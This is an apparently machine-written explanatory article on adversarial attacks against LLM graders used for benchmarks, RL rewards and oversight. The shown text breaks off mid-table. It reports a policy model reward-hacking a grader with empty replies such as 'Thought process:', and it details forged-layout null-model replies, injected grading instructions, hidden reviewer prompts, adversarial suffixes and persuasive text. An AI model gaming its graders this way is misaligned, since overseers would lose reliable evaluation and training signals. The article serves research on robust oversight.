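# Adversarial attacks on LLM graders and what they mean for automated oversight

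## What an LLM grader receives and decides

An LLM grader, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an "evaluator", is a large language model that scores or accepts the output of another system. Developers use graders to mark benchmark answers, to supply the rewards that other models learn from, and to decide whether an output is safe. Automated oversight is the use of AI systems, in place of people, to check, score or filter the work of other AI systems. It depends on the grades being right, and some wrong grades result from adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack on a grader is an answer, or a change to an answer, that earns a better grade without being a better answer.

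### The grader call

A grader call is one request to a language model. The request contains instructions, the question, the answer under review (the candidate answer) and often a standard to judge it against, such as a reference answer (the known correct answer) or a rubric (a list of separate criteria, often with points). Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the operation as *E* ← *P*(*x* ⊕ *C*). Here *x* is the candidate answer, *C* is everything around it, ⊕ joins the two into one input, and *E* is the evaluation that the model *P* generates. The joining matters because the candidate answer, which may come from someone with an interest in the grade, reaches the model in the same stretch of text as the instructions.

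Suppose an LLM grader receives the question "What is the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours?", the reference answer "72 km/h", and the candidate answer "180 divided by 2.5 is 72, so the train averages 72 km/h." It is instructed to say whether the candidate answer agrees with the reference, yes or no. The model generates "yes", and a program picks out that word and marks the answer correct. Nothing in this procedure forces the model to compare the two numbers. The model generates a likely continuation of the text, and "yes" could be likely for other reasons, such as neatly laid out working.

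*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a grader can return: the result, an explanation of the result, and feedback on how to improve the answer.

### Formats

In absolute scoring, the grader receives one answer and returns a number, such as a score from 1 to 10, or a yes/no verdict. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Gu and colleagues cite work in which graders agreed with people more closely when comparing pairs than when assigning scores. Results in one format cannot always be converted into the other. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that scores 5 may lose a direct comparison with one that scores 4, and that a grader may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

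Either format works with or without a reference answer, but the reference can make a large difference. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, grade open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. On twelve of the questions, Lin removed the rubric's criteria and left only the official answer. Agreement between graders barely changed, with the intraclass correlation going from 0.880 to 0.888 (1 means that graders are interchangeable). When Lin also removed the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 7.4% of the full score.

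Grading by rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) add up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divide by the total weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. For the train question, a rubric might treat the value 72 as essential, the division as important and the unit as optional. An answer that shows the division and gives the unit but arrives at 62 would then earn (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0, or half marks, even though the speed is wrong. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighing to the model.

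### What people use graders for

One use of LLM graders is ranking. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine reasoning on detective cases, uses an automated grader because marking by hand takes time and may vary with what the marker has graded before. Its best grading setup gave exactly the same mark as a human marker 87.4% of the time, while two human markers agreed exactly 88.6% of the time.

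LLM graders can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes LLM graders that read transcripts during the training of recent OpenAI models and produce scores that feed into the reward.

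Graders also remove bad items from training data and check the actions of autonomous agents. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists both uses alongside model evaluation. In both uses, the grade determines which data or actions are allowed through, and often no person reviews them afterward.

The main reason to delegate this grading to an LLM is cost. One training run in *Autorubric* (2026) had fifty steps, each with eight answers to each of 32 prompts. The grader judged about 12,800 answers on roughly seven criteria each, and its calls cost about $12 in total. Human labels also go out of date. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) note in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that developers may have to add or relabel safety data, at some expense, as models and their uses change.

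### Reading as a testable property

One can test whether a grader has read an answer without looking inside the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose that the verdict should change when an edit changes the relevant content of the text and stay the same otherwise. For the train answer, putting the conclusion before the working should make no difference, and replacing 72 with 62 should turn "yes" into "no". What counts as relevant depends on the criterion. A change of tone is relevant when the grader checks politeness but not when it checks arithmetic.

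Chen and colleagues measure invariance as the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict holds, and sensitivity as the share of relevant edits after which it changes. Both measures are necessary because a grader that accepts everything has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity. A study that tests only whether verdicts stay the same when length or layout changes cannot distinguish that grader from a careful one. A grader that changes its verdict after any edit is no better, with perfect sensitivity and zero invariance.

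The test had seven graders decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Three human annotators determined which edits changed the claim. At thresholds that kept invariance at 0.90 or above, the graders averaged 0.945 on invariance and 0.319 on sensitivity, so about two in three relevant edits did not change the verdict. Extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5% of verdicts, while deleting a hedge changed only 21%. These edits alter a word or a clause in an otherwise sound sentence, and a grader that misses them may well notice a wrong number when it has a reference answer. In Lin's experiment, the graders gave a blank answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave a sheet of official answers an average of 0.990 of full marks. But a blank sheet is about the easiest test there is, and other graders have wrongly accepted one-word answers.

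The same two-sided test applies to the instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), switching a safety policy from strict to lenient flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, as it should. But moving an exception to another place in the policy without changing its meaning also flipped 6% to 9% of verdicts. In *JudgeSense* (2026), which covered 25 graders, verdicts became less consistent on all four tasks when the same request was worded differently. A measured error rate therefore applies to the combination of a grader and its prompt.

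### Measuring the errors

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong, empty or failing items that the grader accepts. Researchers also call it the "false positive rate" or "over-acceptance". If a grader accepts 6 of 40 wrong answers, the rate is 15%.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack succeeds, but studies define success differently, so their rates can't be compared without checking the definitions. For example, a grader might accept 10 of 100 wrong answers at first, then 37 after an attacker adds a sentence to each. Those 37 include 7 of the original 10 and 30 of the 90 it had rejected. One study could report a success rate of 37%, while another that counts only the initially rejected answers would report 33%. A third might count any rise in score, even if the answer still fails.

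Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The formula is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. The correction matters when most answers are right. The three invented graders below each judge 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

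| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Raw agreement with the truth | Kappa | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 100% |
| Lenient | 90 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 92% | 0.31 | 80% |
| Strict | 84 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 93% | 0.68 | 10% |

Raw agreement barely separates the three. Kappa separates them much better, but it still gives wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers equal weight, and for oversight the two errors are seldom equally bad.

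Kappa also depends on the scale. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts checked an automated grader's verdicts on eligibility criteria for clinical trials. On a scale from 0 to 4, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.694, within the range of agreement among the experts themselves. On yes/no verdicts, kappa was 0.292, with a wide margin of error. A grader can place answers on a scale fairly well and still be poor at deciding which ones pass.

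These figures also don't carry over from one set of answers to another. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compared an automated grader's judgments of whether solutions reached the correct result with those of human reviewers. The correlation was 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for solutions written by language models, even though neither set was written to mislead the grader.

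### Where adversarial answers come from

Some attacks come from people who want a better grade, such as a student, a job applicant, or an author whose paper goes through automated review. They typically submit one answer and have few chances to try again, so the attack has to work the first time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, lists obeying instructions inside the answer among the known faults of LLM graders. This is the most obvious fault for someone in this position to try to exploit.

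A developer who wants a higher ranking has an easier task. The developer can answer the whole benchmark many times, score the results privately with a similar grader, and keep whatever habits of length or layout raise the average. No single answer has to succeed. The developer may not think of this as cheating, since tuning a model to do well on a benchmark is ordinary work.

The remaining source is a policy model, the model that a developer trains on the grader's rewards. No person is behind the individual answer. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the policy model produced sixteen answers to each question, a grader scored them, and training then shifted the model towards the higher-scoring ones. If a flaw in the grader gives an answer a higher score than it deserves, training strengthens whatever produced that answer. This can happen without the model intending to deceive or having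 any notion that a grader exists. Reward hacking means gaining a high reward without doing what the reward should measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the summed rubric verdicts a "training-time proxy objective".

### Why a low average error gives little protection

An error rate measured on a random sample of answers may not hold when answers are selected, as they are in an attack or in training. Suppose a grader accepts a bad answer 5% of the time, and someone prepares eight versions of it. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. With sixteen versions it is about 56%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. In general, if each independent attempt has a chance *s* of acceptance, the probability that at least one of *N* attempts is accepted is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N* (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix,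 or Verify?*).

Honest users of a grader face the same problem when they generate many answers and keep one that passes. Suppose a model gets a hard question right 10% of the time, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tries, 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones pass, so about a third of the accepted answers are wrong. More tries do not reduce that share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling. If the model gets a question right only 1% of the time, 84% of the answers the same grader accepts are wrong.

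LLM graders' errors are correlated. Iyengar analysed verdicts released in 2025 from eight graders on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six graders. If the graders had made errors independently at the same average rate, that share would have been about 15%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel provided about as much information as 2.18 independent graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an equivalent of 3.51 independent graders for a panel of ten. Changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

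A second grader helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. If two graders each accept 5% of bad answers, both will accept a given bad answer 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if their errors are identical. Repeated votes can even increase the share of wrong answers accepted. When Iyengar replaced one call to a randomly chosen grader with the majority of nine, acceptance of wrong MATH-500 answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance fell by a quarter on GPQA, a set of science questions, presumably because the errors there overlapped less.

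Someone who simply retries is less likely to succeed if the grader's errors are dependent across attempts. In the extreme case, the grader accepts every version of 5% of bad answers and no version of the rest, so eight attempts succeed 5% of the time instead of 34%. But an attacker who finds a repeatable error can use it again. A policy model in training can exploit it too, because a consistent error rewards the same behaviour at every update, whereas random errors reward different things each time and largely cancel out.

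## Empty answers that graders accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a policy model learned to exploit a consistent error of this kind. The policy model, Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions with reference answers and produced four answers to each. A larger model of the same family, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 if it judged that the two matched and 0 if not. During training the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When tested on 5,000 new questions, the trained model replied to 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to most of the rest with some version of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader marked about 90% of these replies correct.

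Nobody had designed an attack. Many worked solutions begin with such phrases, so a model in training will probably produce one now and then and stop there. If the grader accepts that fragment, it will earn the reward on almost any question. Collapse does not happen every time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, describes a separate experiment in which five of ten training runs collapsed, most of them settling on empty outputs within about 170 steps.

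### Ten replies without an answer

To find out whether other graders had the same fault, Zhao and colleagues submitted each of ten fixed replies as the answer to every question in five test sets, 18,252 questions in all. Four of the replies were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that announce a solution without giving one: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Three of the test sets cover mathematics: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (olympiad-level problems from 1983 to 2024). The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover general knowledge and open-ended reasoning.

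All ten replies are wrong for every question, so the share of "yes" verdicts is the false acceptance rate. The general-purpose models had explicit instructions to compare only the final answer with the reference, and to output "NO" if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

The table shows ten graders' results and their agreement with human markers on ordinary answers. Developers fine-tuned three of them, Multi-sub RM, Omni-Judge and General-Verifier, specifically to check answers.

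| Grader | Average false acceptance | Highest rate, and where | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1%, blank space on AIME | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0%, blank space on AIME | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9%, "Thought process:" on GSM8K | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6%, "Let's solve this problem step by step." on GSM8K | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1%, "Thought process:" on Multi-subject RLVR | 0.81 |
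| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0%, "Solution" on MATH | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7%, blank space on MATH | not reported |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0%, "Thought process:" on AIME | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3%, "Let's solve this problem step by step." on GSM8K | not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5%, blank space on NaturalReasoning | 0.91 |

The averages hide large differences. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty replies on Multi-subject RLVR and 28.2% on AIME. o1 accepted fewer on the harder problems, with 0.4% on AIME and 17.6% on GSM8K. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the AIME problems but "Solution" for only 0.1%. A developer who tests one empty reply on one set of questions could therefore see almost no errors from a grader that fails badly elsewhere. In training, the highest rate matters more than the average, because a policy model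 needs only one empty reply that the grader accepts.

Blocking the ten strings would not fix the problem. In the team's tests, GPT-4o accepted six close variants of the English phrases at average rates from 5.4% on AIME to 26.3% on GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi also cite an independent study in which simple patterns fooled graders that generate text, whether or not they were fine-tuned for grading, in up to 77.9% of cases. Discriminative graders, which output a score directly instead of writing a verdict, resisted these patterns in that study.

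### Why agreement with people did not reveal the fault

Developers commonly check a grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Zhao and colleagues ran this check on 500 answers, 100 from each test set. Five of the researchers marked the answers without help from language models and settled disagreements by majority vote. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with the human verdicts reached a kappa of 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. A developer relying on that figure would have been satisfied with Qwen2.5-72B, even though it accepted two-thirds of the empty replies and its verdicts had caused the training run to collapse.

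The two results are compatible because the 500 answers were real attempts. Another model wrote them after being told to show its working and then state a final answer, so none was an empty reply such as a lone colon. Kappa also can't be used to estimate how often a grader accepts empty replies. Llama-3-70B and Omni-Judge both had a kappa of 0.81 with people, yet Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of the empty replies and Omni-Judge accepted 14.3%.

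A more recent grader had a similar but smaller gap. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a grader trained to supply rewards judged about 95% of 1,000 ordinary responses correctly, but it accepted 15.1% of responses that contained no final answer. Adding a rule-based check alongside the grader lowered that rate to 11.5% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary responses.

### Does the grader solve the question itself?

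The grader may accept an empty answer because it compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of the candidate's. Given the train question, it would calculate that 180 divided by 2.5 is 72, find 72 in the reference answer, and output "yes", even if the candidate answer were only a colon.

Zhao and colleagues offer this in an appendix as a hypothesis about the largest Qwen graders. They had noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question despite its instructions, which they had seldom seen other models do. They call their evidence a "partial validation" and leave the mechanism to future work.

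That evidence comes from removing the question from the grader's prompt. If the grader receives only the reference and the candidate answer, it has nothing to solve, so it should accept fewer empty answers.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
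| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

On mathematics, removing the question nearly eliminates acceptance of empty replies, as the hypothesis predicts. But on NaturalReasoning, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty replies without the question, so something else must account for those. The drop on GSM8K is also weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the question leaves two short texts side by side, which may make an empty one easier to notice.

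The hypothesis also implies that a grader should accept more empty replies on questions it can solve. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o fit this, since both accepted more on GSM8K than on AIME. Llama-3-8B does not fit, because it accepted 79.1% on GSM8K and 82.0% on AIME, and a small model from 2024 is very unlikely to have solved most of AIME's olympiad problems. o1 also fits poorly. It was built for this sort of reasoning and could solve many AIME problems, but it accepted almost no empty replies there.

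A grader can also accept an empty answer by filling in the missing content from the reference. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found failures in which the grader ignored a one-word answer such as "solution" and reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer. The grader doesn't need a question to do this, so it could explain the NaturalReasoning result, where reference answers are often long. It would not explain why acceptance fell to 4.9% on Multi-subject RLVR, which also has long reference answers. Deng and colleagues observed this failure by reading individual cases and did not measure how often it happens.

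Better evidence supports one part of the self-solving hypothesis, that a grader's own answer to a question can influence its verdict even when it has a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 graders to judge candidate answers against the replacements. A candidate that matched the replacement should have passed, even though it was false. Half of the pairs matched, so a grader that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 92.7% to 35.1%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement was the answer the grader itself had given to the question.

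The experiment does not show why graders accept a lone colon as an answer. All the candidate answers were full sentences, and the worst errors were rejections of answers that matched the reference. To accept an empty reply, a grader would have to use its own answer in place of the candidate answer, which the experiment did not test.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. On the same test, GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, while Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering fell less, from 99.0% to 85.2%. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same leaning in GPT-4o on 50 hand-checked examples and suggests, citing GPT-5.2, that stronger models may be worse. But it bases that suggestion on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a grader, so their result deserves more weight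 here.

### Larger graders and step-by-step grading

A bigger model is not reliably a safer grader. Zhao and colleagues ran the ten replies through the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but its kappa with human markers was 0.10, so it was nearly useless as a grader. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Kappa stayed between 0.80 and 0.88 for every size from 1.5 billion upward, so it did not track these changes.

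The paper hypothesizes that the smallest model matches answers to the reference literally, the next sizes match them loosely, the middle sizes compare them properly, and the largest solve the question themselves. It recommends mid-sized graders, but bases this on one model family. Llama-3 was nearly as bad at 8 billion parameters as at 70 billion.

Two common ways to improve a grader are to have it reason before its verdict and to take the majority of several verdicts. The team combined them, collecting five reasoned verdicts for each reply. Averaged over the five test sets, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The contrast between easy and hard mathematics is more informative than these averages.

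| Grader | GSM8K, direct verdict | GSM8K, reasoning and voting | AIME, direct verdict | AIME, reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 95.5% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 87.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% | 96.7% | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% | 77.9% | 82.0% | 7.9% |

If graders solve the problems themselves, that would produce roughly this pattern. A grader that writes out its reasoning on an arithmetic question is likely to reach the reference answer and output "yes". On an olympiad problem it will often fail to reach the reference answer, which would make it less likely to accept. The study did not test this explanation, and it changed reasoning and voting together, so their effects cannot be separated.

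If this reading is right, Llama-3-8B had a different fault on AIME. It accepted 82.0% of the empty replies when it answered at once and 7.9% when it had to reason first, which looks more like a tendency to say "yes" than the result of any comparison. Reasoning would then reduce this fault but worsen the other, and a developer would have to measure which has the larger effect for a given grader and type of question.

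Lee and colleagues found a similar result. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's drop on SciQ under random replacement grew from 48.7 to 66.2 percentage points, but the drop shrank when the replacement was a plausible answer.

### Training a grader on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues repaired the fault by adding examples of it to a grader's training data. The existing data had 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer and a yes/no label. They drew 20,000 questions from these at random, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it "NO". A typical first sentence is that, to solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median and average of the donations, which sounds like the start of a solution but mostly restates the question. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000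 examples.

The repaired 7B grader accepted the ten empty replies 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The figures for the 32B grader were 0.8% and 5.4%. None of the ten replies appeared in the added data, so the graders had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

The repaired 7B grader remained accurate on ordinary answers. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.90. On VerifyBench, a public test of graders that use reference answers, it scored 94.45%. Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had trained from the same base model on the original 160,000 examples, scored 95.00%. On the harder version of the test, the repaired grader scored 84.40% and Multi-sub RM scored 82.50%.

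Plain Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty replies and Multi-sub RM accepted 1.1%, so most of the reduction came with ordinary fine-tuning for the task, together with the slightly different instructions that Multi-sub RM uses. The truncated answers account for the further drop from 1.1% to 0.1% and, more usefully, for the drop in the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%.

All ten test replies were punctuation or opening phrases, the same general type as the truncated sentences. The authors note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that signal checking or reconsidering, might also fool a grader, but leave these to future work. They report results for the six variant phrases only for GPT-4o. They also did not train a policy model against the repaired graders, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

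A repaired grader that almost never accepts ten known empty replies may still accept others, and training would reinforce any that the policy model found. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar repair by another group, who fine-tuned graders on the strings known to fool them. A new search then found other strings that the repaired graders accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. That search was deliberate, and a policy model in training might not find the same strings.

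### One constant reply to every question

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) had shown earlier, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, that an answer unrelated to the question could win on public leaderboards. They entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question, in three benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the grader. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each answer with one from a reference model, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

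| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified entry before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The team first tried constant replies that claimed to be excellent answers or asked for a high mark, but GPT-4 gave these win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A reply that imitated the layout of the grading request worked because the grader mistook forged material for the real question and answers. A hand-written version reached a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8%, and automated refinement raised this to 86.5%. The team did this without seeing the benchmark's questions.

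AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts win rates for length because graders tend to favour long answers. The null model's reply was short, and the adjustment raised its win rate above the unadjusted 76.9%.

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 had a competing answer but no reference answer, and the attack depended on confusing it about which text was which. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, graders were given the correct answer and still accepted replies that contained no instructions or forged text. A defence against forged layout, such as separating the candidate answer more strictly from the rest of the request, would not stop a reply that consists of "Solution".

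In January 2026, Deng and colleagues tested a grader that resisted both kinds of reply much better. They replaced student answers to science questions with fixed texts: bare ones such as "solution" or "I don't know", persuasive ones, and ones that imitated the grading format. The grader had the question, the reference answer and a rubric describing five possible labels. It gave over 90% of the replacements one of the three labels for answers that are irrelevant, contradictory or outside the subject.

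The grader was Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that had accepted "Solution" for 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the test set. The rubric is a likely reason for the difference. It describes five labels, one of which fits an empty answer, whereas a yes/no grader has to use "no" for both wrong and missing answers. But the questions and the wording of the instructions also differed between the two studies, and Deng and colleagues did not test the same texts without the rubric.

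Their grader was also mediocre on real answers. Its kappa with the expert labels was 0.51 for a correct/incorrect verdict and 0.34 for the five labels, and it often marked irrelevant student answers as partially correct. So a grader that handles empty answers well may still be mediocre on ordinary ones. In the earlier study, Qwen2.5-72B's high kappa likewise did not mean that it handled empty answers well.

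All the graders in the table of ten replies date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Nobody seems to have published tests of these replies on 2026 models, and Gupta and Joshi, writing in October 2026, still cite the 2025 rates. The nearest results on newer graders are mixed. Lin's graders rejected every blank answer, but Lin did not test answers containing only an opening phrase. The purpose-built grader in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* still accepted more than a tenth of the responses that never reached an answer.

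## Wording that raises the grade of an unchanged answer

An answer with real content can also earn undeserved marks. An answer of 62 km/h to the train question is wrong whatever sentence follows it, yet in several experiments, adding a sentence or rewording the same text changed the grade. The wording was of three kinds: phrases found by automated search, text written as an instruction to the grader, and ordinary persuasion or polish.

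### Phrases found by search

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for phrases of up to four words that would raise the score of any text when added to its end. The search used FlanT5-xl, a small open model, and only 40 machine-written summaries and 24 chatbot replies. They then added the phrases to summaries and replies that the search had not used. The table shows the effect of four-word phrases on FlanT5-xl itself.

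| Text, and the quality graded | Absolute score, before | Absolute score, after | Chance of winning a pairwise comparison, before | Chance of winning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50% | 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50% | 57.1% |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50% | 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 50% | 54.1% |

Scores go up to 5 and are on a different scale from chances of winning, so the team also looked at how an attacked text ranked among its unaltered competitors. Four added words put nearly every text in first place with absolute scoring, but the rank improved only a little with pairwise comparison.

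The failure occurs when the grader converts text into a score. Raina and colleagues suggest that the search finds inputs that the model handles poorly and that happen to score high. In a pairwise comparison, the phrase has to make the grader prefer the answer containing it to whichever answer it is compared with, which is harder. It also has to work in both positions, because the team ran every comparison in both orders.

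Absolute scoring may also have been easier to fool because FlanT5-xl was a worse grader when it used it, but this would not explain every result. For the overall quality of summaries, the model's correlation with human ratings was 0.25 with absolute scoring and 0.55 with pairwise comparison. For the continuity of replies, both correlations were about 0.43, yet absolute scoring was still far easier to fool.

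An attacker often can't run a search on the target grader, so the team tested whether phrases found on one model also worked on others. Phrases found on FlanT5-xl raised the absolute scores that Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 gave for the continuity of replies. They worked less well when the more powerful models judged overall quality, and results on summaries were mixed. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to the shorter phrases, possibly because the longer ones fitted quirks of FlanT5-xl. The team did not test transfer for pairwise comparison. These models are long out of date, so the results don't measure how vulnerable current graders are, but the experiment showed that an attacker can prepare a phrase on one grader and use it on another.

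Such phrases read oddly, so a filter might detect them. Raina and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, and flagged texts with high values. In a test set where half of the texts contained a phrase, the filter's best F1 scores ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. F1 combines the share of attacked texts that the filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

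Those figures are weaker than they sound, since a filter that flagged every text would have scored 0.67. At the low end of the range, the filter caught 99% of attacked texts, but its precision of 54% implies that it also flagged about 85% of clean ones. At the high end, it caught 85% of attacked texts and flagged about 23% of clean ones. If one submission in a hundred contained an attack phrase, more than 95% of the texts flagged by even this better filter would be clean. The authors concede that an attacker who adapts to the filter may be able to get past it.

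### Text that the grader takes as an instruction

The grader receives the developer's instructions and the answer as one text, so if the answer contains a sentence saying what mark to give, the grader may follow it as though the developer had written it. The grader may interpret the answer correctly and still fail to separate it from the grading task. The forged layout that let a constant reply win AlpacaEval 2.0 exploited the same weakness.

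Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tried such instructions on five graders and four tasks, with 50 items for each combination. A plain command succeeded in 57.5% to 66.7% of attempts on three open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, compared with 32.4% on GPT-4 and 29.8% on Claude 3 Opus. When the authors surrounded the command with material that looked relevant to the task, the rates rose to 41.2% on GPT-4 and 38.5% on Claude 3 Opus. They counted an attempt as successful if the score rose or fell by at least two points or the verdict changed, so the rates may overstate how often an attacker would gain a better mark.

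Commands of this kind have no legitimate reason to be in an answer, so a filter can search for text that addresses the grader, and an institution can forbid it. Some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, and conferences have responded with sanctions. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, treats hidden prompts as an ethics violation that can lead to rejection without review. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, penalties can extend to an author's other submissions.

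### Persuasion inside a wrong solution

An attacker can persuade a grader without running a search or issuing a command. The grader correctly treats the added sentence as part of the answer but then counts it as evidence, even though a claim about a solution doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is right.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested this with mathematics, where tone should make no difference. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, which people then checked. Fourteen graders scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without persuasive text. The persuasive text used seven techniques, each with five prepared wordings. The table covers four of the graders (Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) on the six benchmarks, or 24 cases for each technique.

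| Technique | What the added text does | Cases in which the average score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Stresses the writer's effort and expects fair treatment in return | 23 of 24 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | Appeals to the grader's supposed earlier judgments | 22 of 24 | 3.55% |
| Identity | Presents agreement as part of the grader's role | 20 of 24 | 2.33% |
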